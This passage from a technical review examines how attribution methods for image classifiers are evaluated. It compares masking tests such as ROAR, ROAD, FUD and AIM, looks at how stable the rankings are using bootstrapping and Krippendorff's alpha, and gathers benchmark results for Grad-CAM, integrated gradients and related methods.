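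| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal at every level on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. Squaring a single map ranks pixels the same way as taking absolute values, and it moved gradients and integrated gradients slightly ahead of random. Ranking pixels by signed values therefore caused part of their poor result.

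The companion test reversed the order. Networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels from integrated gradients reached 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.6% for a random 10% and 63.3% for SmoothGrad-Squared. Networks trained on only the bottom 10% from integrated gradients, the pixels left after removing the top 90%, also beat the random selection, with 68.2%. This may be because the ranking is signed, so the bottom holds pixels with large negative attributions, which also carry information. The shape of the mask, discussed below, is another possible reason.

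#### The data or the model

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures retrained models, so it indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, not those of one model. Suppose every photograph of a horse in a dataset has a copyright notice in the corner, and the classifier uses only the notice to identify horses. A faithful map marks the notice, so ROAR removes it and trains a new network. That network learns to recognise the horses themselves and accuracy stays high, so the faithful map scores poorly.

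Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are removed, so they measure it at several levels of removal. They also argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model.

Their demonstration on artificial data shows that the two questions can have different answers. They generated 16 features, only four of which contained information about the class, and removed the other 12 first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the informative features started to go, which they count in ROAR's favour. But all 16 features also shared a source of noise much stronger than the signal. If one feature is z + η and another is η, subtracting the second from the first leaves z. A linear model fitted to these data therefore gives weight to the 12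 uninformative features to cancel the noise. The original model did depend on them, as the test without retraining showed, even though ROAR correctly showed that they contained no information about the class.

#### A preference for blocks

ROAR also has its own bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two controls on CUB-200, another dataset of bird species. Without using the model, one control removed random pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle.

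| Share removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can compensate for scattered gaps, because neighbouring pixels are similar, but it can't reconstruct a bird's missing head. Retraining therefore reverses the bias of ordinary masking and favours compact masks over scattered ones. A method that does well both with and without retraining is unlikely to owe both results to how scattered or compact its maps are. The table also weakens Hooker and colleagues' defence, since accuracy can drop sharply even when the removed pixels were chosen without using the model.

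Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. The blurring used only the map, so it could not add information about the network. Yet it lowered accuracy after retraining, which counts as an improvement in ROAR, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. A filter that spreads each local maximum to its neighbours lowered it in 74. They prove that a map can score better without containing more information about the model, using an image of two random pixels in which only the first determines the class. One model's map ranks the first pixel higher, and another's ranks the second higher. Replacing both maps with one that always ranks the first pixel higher removes everything they revealed about the models, but it improves the ROAR score because the test then always deletes the pixel that determines the class.

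Blurring may make a map's pixel ranking more accurate if the map is noisy and important pixels tend to lie together. The random blocks are better evidence of bias because they contain no signal to recover. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested that smoothness might be helping Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10. Its own method, once smoothed, performed about as well as Grad-CAM. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's masks alongside its ROAR score.

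### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

Suppose a dataset contains tall bottles and wide bowls, and a perfect map marks exactly the object in each image. Filling the marked pixels with grey turns every bottle into a tall grey patch and every bowl into a wide one. The objects are gone, but a retrained network can still classify every image by the shape of the patch. Its accuracy under ROAR would not drop, so the perfect map would appear to have marked no useful pixels.

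In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found this leak in practice. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values, and it could predict the class. The masks held almost as much information about the class as the masked images. This could help explain why both the top and the bottom pixels from integrated gradients beat a random selection in ROAR, since a random mask has no shape that the model could use to predict the class. The edge detector's poor result is also consistent with this, because removing edges leaves an outline of the object.

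Their remedy, ROAD ("RemOve And Debias"), makes the mask hard to see. Each masked pixel gets a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise because a perfectly smooth patch would reveal the mask. If the neighbours are also masked, the program solves a system of linear equations for all the missing values together. The tester can then query the original network, which takes far less computation than retraining.

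Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, show how much the choice of fill changes the results by testing zero replacement and a ROAD-style fill on nine combinations of image dataset and network. The first four columns give the average drop in accuracy as the top-ranked pixels are masked, up to half the image, divided by the drop from masking the whole image. The last column gives the rank correlation between the methods' order under MoRF and under LeRF, averaged over the nine combinations.

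| Replacement | Grad-CAM | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Random order | MoRF–LeRF agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| ROAD-style fill | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With zero replacement, a random order did as well as Grad-CAM, and the two masking orders tended to produce opposite rankings of the methods. With the ROAD-style fill, Grad-CAM did better than both gradient methods, the random order did much worse, and the rankings from the two masking orders were much more consistent. Agreement ranged from 0.82 for one network on ImageNet to −0.02 for the same type of network on brain scans.

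Better agreement doesn't prove that the ranking is right because, as Hsieh and colleagues point out, interpolation can produce consistent rankings while leaving evidence in the image. ROAD removes less evidence for a speckled map than for a smooth one because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. This may explain part of Grad-CAM's advantage. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

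### Preparing one network for masked inputs

A method related to ROAR takes less compute because it trains a single network to handle masked images and uses it to test every attribution method. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that Hsieh and colleagues describe, fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked images. The random masks don't depend on any attribution map or on the class, so the network can't learn to predict the class from their shape.

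The fine-tuned network may still depend on different pixels than the original network does. Training with missing pixels encourages a network to use redundant evidence, as may have happened with the more robust ResNet50 that Blücher and colleagues tested. Training on one kind of mask also doesn't make every other kind familiar. For example, a large grey patch may still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on images with scattered gaps. The approach works best if masking is part of the original training, because the tester examines the same network that people will use.

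Qiu and colleagues adjust the classifier's output without changing the classifier. They train a second network to estimate how closely a masked image resembles the training data, from 0 for a fully grey image to 1 for the original, and multiply the class probability by this estimate. The adjustment never raises a probability, so it can correct unjustified confidence but cannot restore a score that fell because the image looked strange. Such drops are the main worry in a deletion test.

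### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

Picard and colleagues found that simple replacements for masked pixels either left information in the image or made it look strange. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*. Their method, FUD, fills in the masked pixels with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps.

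FUD first replaces the masked pixels with noise. The diffusion model then makes the image gradually more realistic, and after every step the program resets the visible pixels to their original values. Near the end, it adds a correction that moves the fill away from the class under test. The direction of each late step is

∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

The first term makes the image x more realistic, and the second lowers the classifier's probability for class y. According to the text, the correction applies only in the last 5% of the steps, because the classifier's gradient is unreliable on noisy images. The printed pseudocode applies it in the earlier steps instead, so anyone reimplementing FUD should check the released code.

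The test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and records the classifier's confidence, with higher confidence indicating a better map. Scoring one map takes about four seconds at the setting used in the paper, so scoring 11 methods on 1,000 images takes roughly 12 hours.

Zhu and colleagues used an out-of-distribution detector to check whether the filled images look familiar. A detection score of 0.5 means the detector distinguishes them from intact photographs no better than chance, and 1 means it always distinguishes them.

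| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD did best on both networks, but on ResNet-50 ROAD came close with much less computation. FUD's curves also fell more steadily. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, a measure of how consistently confidence declined (maximum 1) was 0.22 with insertion and deletion and 0.69 with FUD. A steadier decline is not necessarily more accurate, since a network's response can change direction as pixels return, as in the ladybug example. The correction may also produce some of the steadiness, because a larger gap gives it more pixels with which to lower the score.

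In a masking test, it is a warning sign when the filled images closely resemble the originals, although Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage. After half the pixels were masked using a map from integrated gradients, the filled images had a structural similarity of 0.95 to the originals, where 1 means identical, so the diffusion model had restored most of what the test removed. The correction is supposed to keep this restored content from supporting the class, but a slight change that lowers a classifier's score while leaving the picture nearly intact is an adversarial perturbation. FUD can thus restore visible evidence for the class and then add evidence against it that only the classifier responds to.

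Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the unimportant pixels would amplify such adversarial effects, which is one reason they don't run that test. FUD therefore tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary.

The new test, FUD, ranked the methods quite differently from insertion. ISA fell from first of 11 to tenth, while integrated gradients rose from seventh to third. Some of the same researchers had invented ISA, so the test wasn't designed to favor their own work. But the researchers had no network whose important pixels were known, so they couldn't check which ranking was right.

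### Taking values from an adversarial image

Hsieh and colleagues deliberately use adversarial perturbation in their test, Adversarial Information Masking (AIM). AIM makes an altered copy of each image by starting from a small random change and taking 10 steps that increase the classifier's error, with a fixed limit on how much any pixel can change. They set this limit so that the classifier's accuracy on the fully altered copies is close to chance. To mask a pixel, the tester replaces its value with the one from the altered copy. The tester masks pixels in MoRF and LeRF order and compares the curves. Every attribution method uses the same altered copy of each image, so making the copies adds little computation.

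On the same scale as before, the accuracy drop on the nine image combinations was 0.72 for Grad-CAM, 0.67 for both gradients and integrated gradients, and 0.53 for a random order. AIM separates Grad-CAM from random, which zero replacement did not. AIM's MoRF and LeRF rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the ROAD-style fill. On ImageNet, however, the ROAD-style fill was more consistent with all three networks.

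Hsieh and colleagues also check that a random ranking produces no gap between the MoRF and LeRF curves. This is a weak test of a method for replacing masked pixels, because the gap for a random ranking averages zero whatever the replacement values are. On images, AIM and zero replacement both passed, with average gaps of 0.000 and −0.001, even though zero replacement had made a random ranking look as good as Grad-CAM.

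AIM changes pixels only slightly, so the object remains visible, and the copied values add evidence against the class rather than removing the original evidence. This changes what the test measures. For example, in the four-pixel linear model from the opening section, if no pixel can move by more than 0.1, the attack on each pixel lowers the score by 0.1 times the size of its weight.

| Pixel | Weight | Contribution | Drop under AIM |
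|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The best order is now B, C, A, D, which ranks the pixels by the size of their gradients. Ranking them by their true contributions puts A and D first, the two pixels with the smallest drops. On a linear model, AIM therefore gives the highest scores to maps of sensitivity. On a deep network, the link to the gradient is looser because the attack takes several steps and alters all the pixels together, but the test still measures where small, harmful changes have the most effect. It is more useful for finding pixels an attacker could exploit than for finding which parts of the photograph the classifier used.

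### When the response to masked images is what matters

All these remedies treat the network's reaction to unfamiliar images as an error to remove. The contrary view is that a classifier is a function of any image, so its score for a masked photograph is as much a fact about the classifier as its score for an intact one. On this view, if a few hundred black dots destroy a prediction, the model has that weakness, and a test that hides it doesn't accurately describe the model in use.

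Ordinary masking is appropriate when the classifier will receive altered images in use. A camera may have dead pixels or dirt on its lens, a sticker may cover part of a road sign, or an archive may black out faces before it runs a classifier. The tester should mask with the shapes and colours that will really occur and check whether the attribution map predicts the effect. Retraining or a realistic fill would make this test less accurate. Ordinary masking is also enough for someone who has to predict the effect of one specified change, because the model's response to that change is by definition the correct answer.

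If blackening a cat's ears lowers a classifier's score, the classifier may have used the ears to recognise the cat in the intact photograph, or the unfamiliar black triangles may have lowered the score themselves. Trying several different fills, and masking regions of the same size and shape elsewhere in the photograph, helps to separate these explanations, which the drop alone can't do. A biologist who wants to know which parts of a bird distinguish two species is studying the birds and uses the original classifier only as a tool. ROAR suits this purpose because it retrains a model on masked images and so tests what information remains in the data, provided that the shape of the mask doesn't reveal the species.

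## Checking that the ranking of methods is stable

A masking test usually produces one average score per attribution method, and a few images can determine which method has the best average. Suppose a tester computes the AOPC, where higher is better, for two methods on five images.

| Image | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | +0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
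| 4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.36 | +0.07 |

Method A has the higher mean, but method B wins on four of the five images and has the higher median, 0.35 against 0.32. Real scores can be even more skewed. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues measured how much attribution maps change when the image changes slightly in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026). For Grad-CAM++ on a vision transformer, the median over 100 images was 2.0 and the mean was 18.1, because a few images had very high values, including one of 523.

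Bootstrapping measures how much an average depends on which images were in the test. The tester draws five images at random from the original five, allowing repeats, averages their differences, and repeats this thousands of times. In the example, each draw has a (4/5)⁵, or about 33%, chance of leaving out image 1, and every draw without it puts method B ahead, so a 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

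### Measuring agreement between images

Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic for how well several raters agree. Tomsett and colleagues apply it to masking tests by treating the ranking of methods on each image as one rater's opinion:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if they disagree more than expected by chance.

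With only two methods and many images, alpha depends on a single number, the share p of images on which the first method wins. Two images picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), against ½ by chance, so

α = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Researchers often consider ratings unreliable if alpha is below 0.65. Alpha reaches 0.65 only if one of the two methods wins on about 90% of the images. If it wins on 60%, alpha is only 0.04. For the five images in the table, the small-sample version of the formula gives an alpha of 0.28.

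The average can be right even when alpha is low. If a method wins on 60% of 10,000 images, it almost certainly wins more often overall, but it will still be the worse choice for about four in ten new images. The disagreement may arise because the metric is erratic or because different methods suit different images, and alpha can't be used to tell which.

### Four methods and an edge detector on CIFAR-10

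In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues tested attribution methods on a small convolutional network that classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared the absolute gradient, gradient-times-input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores) and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several references to approximate Shapley values. An edge detector and random pixel orders served as controls. In each of the 10,000 test images, they masked up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, replacing them with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours.

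When the most relevant pixels were masked first (MoRF), gradient-times-input had the best average with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP had the best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were masked first (LeRF), both replacements gave the same ranking, nearly the reverse of the MoRF one. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient-times-input came last.

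So an ordering that ignores the network beat most of the methods that explain it. Tomsett and colleagues point out that edge-like maps give their lowest scores to large areas of even colour, and that filling these areas with the mean colour removes little information. Gradient-times-input and DeepSHAP did worse than random because LeRF masks their lowest-ranked pixels first, and those pixels have negative attributions. Both methods did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. On most of the others, the probability was already so close to 1 that removing evidence against the class could hardly raise it.

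The table gives alpha for the rankings on individual images.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
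| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Even the highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65. It is also partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low under MoRF on most images. Without the edge detector, the value falls to 0.37. The confidence intervals for the average scores were so narrow that they barely show on the published plots. The experiment therefore measured the averages precisely, but they predicted poorly which method would do best on any one image.

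Tomsett and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between different methods' scores across the images. Without the edge detector, the average correlation was 0.47 to 0.67 for MoRF and 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel metric. A high correlation means that the same images get high scores whichever method ranks their pixels. This is a good reason to compare methods image by image, since subtracting one score from the other removes the variation they share. If two methods' scores have the same variance and an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.67, the variance of their difference is a third of what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

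The third check correlates different metrics for the same method. The single-pixel metric correlated with MoRF at only 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the method. Even the two versions of MoRF, one using the mean colour and the other random colours, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics measured different properties.

A high AOPC is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, so a positive correlation between the two means that they disagree. DeepSHAP's correlation of 0.77 means that it mostly did badly in one test on the images where it did well in the other. Images whose class score falls sharply whichever pixels are masked would produce this pattern. By the same reasoning, the negative correlations between the single-pixel metric and LeRF (−0.09 to −0.22) show weak agreement, although the paper counts them as inconsistency.

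### Repetitions on other networks

Later studies found the same problem on larger networks, though not for every metric. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) tested 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most metrics had low alphas. The alphas were generally highest on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and no metric was the most consistent on every dataset.

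The study also reports the share of images on which one method beats another, which is easier to use than alpha when choosing between two methods. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT's Rescale rule on 60% to 80% of the images by most metrics. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric, so using DeepSHAP there would have taken more computation and usually given a worse result.

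Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in the metric itself. Tomsett and colleagues reasoned that the maps and the network are deterministic, so they didn't check whether scores repeat. But the random colours and groups of pixels still change from run to run. The 2022 study therefore computed its Sensitivity-n correlation 100 times for every image. On large photographs, masking random segments instead of random pixels gave much more repeatable scores.

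Nishankar and colleagues provide an extreme case of such noise. They tested 13 methods on eight networks with the subset correlation, using 1,000 images but only 20 random groups of pixels per image. The average correlations were all between −0.07 and +0.09, while the standard deviation between images was 0.22 to 0.25. Correlations from 20 unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, so sampling noise alone would produce this spread. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher across the networks, found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.57). They also took absolute values of all the maps, and they rightly limit their conclusion to this set-up.

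Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by changing the classifier. They trained ResNet-50 networks partly on masked images and with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for the metric that measures the fall in confidence after masking the highlighted regions, but dropped from 0.61 to 0.50 for the one that measures the fall when only those regions remain. Averaged over eight metrics and five datasets, alpha rose by 0.07.

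Unfamiliar images therefore explain some of the disagreement, but apparently not most of it. The paper reports all the changes for this training method as significant, but its test treats the 5,000 bootstrap values from each network as independent observations, so even a trivial difference would count as significant.

A test can rank attribution methods consistently without masking any pixels. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, put four photographs in a mosaic, two of them from the class to explain, and measured how much of the attribution fell on those two. Alpha on ImageNet ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. However, they acknowledge that a map gets a perfect score even if it marks only a single pixel in a photograph of the right class.

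Agreement between metrics has not improved much either. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight methods on a ResNet-50. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score, 0.059, but ranked seventh on ROAD, which fills masked pixels from their neighbours. In *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, the rankings from Sensitivity-n correlated at about 0.5 to 0.65 with those from several other faithfulness metrics, while the rankings from infidelity did not correlate with them.

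### Choosing settings that make a method win

A tester can exploit this instability. Wickstrøm and colleagues searched 18 combinations of commonly used settings: three step sizes, three replacements (normal noise, uniform noise and blur), and maps with or without normalisation. They used the area under the masking curve, where lower is better, to compare LRP, the gradient and Kernel SHAP on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, chest X-rays and ImageNet.

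The study's first attack is to pick the settings that give one method its best score. This cut LRP's area on MNIST from 25.2 to 7.9, but the drop overstates the danger. Areas in the study go as high as 167, so they must be totals over the steps rather than averages. Masking 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 therefore roughly halves the area for any method, because it halves the number of steps.

The second attack is more serious. It applies the same settings to all three methods and looks for the combination that most favours one of them. These are the areas on the X-rays:

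| Settings | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method ranks first under some choice of test settings. Some of the gaps are small, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for them, but LRP's move from first to last is large. On ImageNet, however, where only 100 images were used, the gradient ranked first under every setting tested, although its lead over Kernel SHAP could shrink from 3% to 0.6%.

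The proposed remedy is the Mean Resilience Rank. For each combination of settings, the tester ranks the M methods from 0 (lowest area) to M − 1, divides by M, and averages over all the combinations:

MRR = average over settings of (rank / M)

Across the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. A random ranking of three methods would average 0.33, so LRP's lead is slight. The gradient ranked last, although it had ranked first on three of the four datasets with the starting settings.

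An average rank is harder to manipulate than a single result, but including several similar settings that suit a method will still improve its rank. The average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison, and it doesn't show how large the gaps between methods are. It is therefore best published alongside the result for every combination.

### Comparing areas from different classifiers

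A deletion area depends on the classifier's confidence as well as the map. Suppose the probability of the class falls from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in one network, and from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in another. The averages are 0.50 and 0.25, so the second network's map looks twice as good, even though both curves have the same shape.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, faced this problem when comparing a new type of transformer with existing ones. They rescale the curve before taking its area. If m_k is the average probability after k steps,

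normalised m_k = (m_k − min m) / (max m − min m)

Both curves in the example become 1, 0.5, 0, 0, with an average of 0.375.

The formula is safe only if the test masks the whole image. If the test stops early, the formula also turns a useless map's curve of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 into 1, 0.5, 0. The formula also can't fully correct for differences in confidence between networks, because the softmax is not linear. Suppose the log-odds in a two-class network fall from 4 to 2 to 0, and those in a less confident network fall from 2 to 1 to 0. The normalised probabilities at the middle step are 0.79 and 0.61. If the tester records the log-odds instead, both normalised curves are 1, 0.5, 0.

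*Normalized AOPC* (2024) addresses another obstacle, which is that the best and worst scores any ranking can reach differ between networks. Two small functions from earlier sections show why this matters. Let all three pixels be 1, with the third irrelevant, and mask them with black. For min(1, i₁ + i₂), the AOPC lies between 0.25 and 0.50, depending on the order. For min(i₁, i₂), it lies between 0.50 and 0.75. A score of 0.50 is therefore the best possible for the first function and the worst possible for the second. Rescaling the curves doesn't help, because both are already 1, 1, 0, 0. The score has to be compared with the limits for that network:

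normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The limits can differ even between two copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Finding them exactly for n patches takes up to 2ⁿ runs of the classifier. This is 1,024 runs for ten patches but infeasible for a few hundred patches, so a test on photographs needs an approximate search. According to the paper, normalisation is unnecessary when the only aim is to rank methods on one network.

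### A checklist for running or reviewing a comparison

Intervals should come from paired differences between methods on the same images. Trędowicz and colleagues do this with 10,000 bootstrap samples and correct for the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of five equally good methods takes ten tests, which, if independent, would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. Their Holm–Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

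Testing on more images does not make up for testing too few trained networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* has 594 measurements for each type of network, but they come from only three trained copies. The paper warns that its narrow intervals describe those measurements and understate how much the results might vary if the networks were retrained.

| Check | What to do | What failure looks like |
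|---|---|---|
| Random control | Average several random orders, using blocks if the maps are coarse | A method does no better than random |
| Edge control | Put an edge detector through the same test | The edge detector matches or beats the attribution methods |
| Paired intervals | Bootstrap the differences over images, and over trained copies if the claim covers retraining | The interval includes zero, or the paper gives only averages |
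| Agreement per image | Report the share of images won, the median difference and alpha | The method with the best mean loses on most images, or alpha is near zero |
| Repeat runs | Repeat any random step with new seeds | The order of the methods changes with the seed |
| Several replacements and step sizes | Show the result for every combination | The winner leads with only one replacement or step size |
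| Settings fixed on separate images | Choose the settings on one set of images and report results on another | The lead shrinks or disappears on the second set, or the paper doesn't say how it chose the settings |
| Normalisation across classifiers | Rescale the scores before comparing networks | The less confident network appears to have the better maps |
| Code and full settings | Release the code, the settings and the scores for each image | Another person can't reproduce the published ranking |

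Using separate images protects against settings that did well by luck, but not against a setting that favours one method on every image, such as a replacement for masked pixels that matches the method's reference.

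## Which methods win on larger networks, and where they disagree

Two results recur across studies of large image classifiers, although no attribution method performs best on all of them. On photographs, integrated gradients tends to beat Grad-CAM when the tester removes the highest-ranked pixels, while Grad-CAM tends to do better when the tester keeps or restores them. Averaging over several references usually improves integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Most other rankings come from one or two studies, which often use the same method name for different calculations.

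### The studies and their scores

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used ImageNet and ten medical image datasets, but did not test gradient-times-input or DeepLIFT. Kakati and Puhan tested gradient-times-input and their own DeepLIFT-style method, MambaLIFT, on VMamba. Kavak and Wachinger asked whether integrated gradients improves when a generative model supplies the path from the reference to the image.

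*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) removes only pixels that kept their high rank when the image changed slightly. Two earlier benchmarks cover more metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, which applies 20 metrics to 17 methods. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applies five metrics to nine image classifiers.

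| Study | Networks | Images | Replacement | Metric | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowsar and colleagues | ResNet-50 (also ViT-Base, CLIP) | 5,000 from ImageNet | not given | deletion (lower is better) / insertion (higher is better) | integrated gradients 0.055 / 0.320; occlusion 0.073 / 0.248; Grad-CAM 0.165 / 0.630 |
| Kakati and Puhan | VMamba-T (also VMamba-B) | 1,000 held-out from ImageNet | mean colour (also blur) | LeRF minus MoRF area of the logit (higher is better) | random 0.01; gradient-times-input 0.12; integrated gradients with noise references 2.54; MambaLRP 3.88; MambaLIFT 4.16 |
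| Kavak and Wachinger | ResNet-50, PVT-v2-B2 (a transformer) | 1,000 from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets, 1,020 of flowers | dataset mean colour | deletion / insertion, averaged over six combinations | gradient-times-input 0.199 / 0.293; integrated gradients with black reference 0.264 / 0.277; with generated path 0.136 / 0.335 |
| Anani and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 100 from ImageNet | zero | fall in confidence as stable top pixels are removed | LRP and RISE fastest, Grad-CAM slowest, with maps computed at the input layer |
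| Klein and colleagues | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0, DeiT (a transformer) | ImageNet, retinal scans, aerial photographs | depends on the metric | rank out of 17 on deletion / insertion | integrated gradients 1 / 5; DeepLIFT 2 / 6; gradient-times-input 5 / 8; LRP 11 / 14; Grad-CAM 12 / 11; occlusion 15 / 12 |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 5,000 from ImageNet | not given in the main paper | AOPC / gap between LeRF and MoRF curves (higher is better for both) | integrated gradients 0.709 / 0.377; Grad-CAM 0.628 / 0.424; random 0.599 / 0.008 |

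Scores should be compared only within a row, because the studies differ in their networks, replacements and recorded outputs.

### Fine-grained maps and coarse maps

Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. On ResNet-50 each of these maps is a 7 by 7 grid, so enlarging the combined map to the size of the image produces a few smooth blobs. Integrated gradients scores every pixel separately and produces a speckled map.

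On ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods that Kowsar and colleagues tested, but the worst deletion score. On CLIP, integrated gradients again had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.068 against 0.248) and a worse insertion score (0.298 against 0.384). On ViT-Base, the two methods had almost equal deletion scores, but Grad-CAM still had the better insertion score. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* reports these scores.

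Li and colleagues found the same contrast on ResNet-50. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, Grad-CAM hardly beat a random order, with an AOPC of 0.628 against 0.599. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, the average drop was 0.204 for Grad-CAM and 0.332 for integrated gradients, calculated by subtracting the gap between the curves from the AOPC. Grad-CAM was therefore better at finding pixels that had little effect on the classifier's output.

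The earlier comparisons of mask shapes showed that scattered masks can damage a photograph more than compact ones, which would favour integrated gradients on deletion. This effect probably doesn't explain Li and colleagues' result, because in their test a random order of 16 by 16 patches scored 0.596, almost the same as a random order of pixels.

#### A steep drop followed by a stall

A fine-grained map can highlight a few very important pixels but miss the rest of the evidence. In the 2021 review by Samek, Montavon and colleagues, first posted in 2020, masking pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients made the score drop steeply at first and then level off. The invented curves below show how such a map can win or lose depending on where the test stops.

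| Share of pixels masked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with fine-grained map | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Score with coarse map | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fine-grained map does better than the coarse map after 20% of the pixels are masked, but worse over the whole image. The area under its curve, drawn with straight lines between the points, is 0.44, against 0.34 for the coarse map, and a smaller area is better. Zimmermann and Loho's results on VGG16 show a similar reversal, with DeepLIFT ahead of a coarser map at 5% of the pixels and behind it at 20%.

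A likely cause is that the strongest attributions mark pixels the network is very sensitive to, while noise determines much of the ranking of the remaining pixels. The test then masks parts of the object and the background at similar rates. Simple inpainting, which the review used, may prolong the stall because the neighbours of an isolated masked pixel still show most of what was there.

A stall hardly affects a deletion score if the class probability is already near zero. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, integrated gradients had an average probability of only 0.055 over the curve on ResNet-50, which leaves little room for a long stall at a high probability. Recording the logit could reveal a stall at a low probability.

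#### When the test masks regions

Klein and colleagues' results show how much the scale of the mask matters. The table gives each method's rank among 17, based on its scores across three networks and three image datasets.

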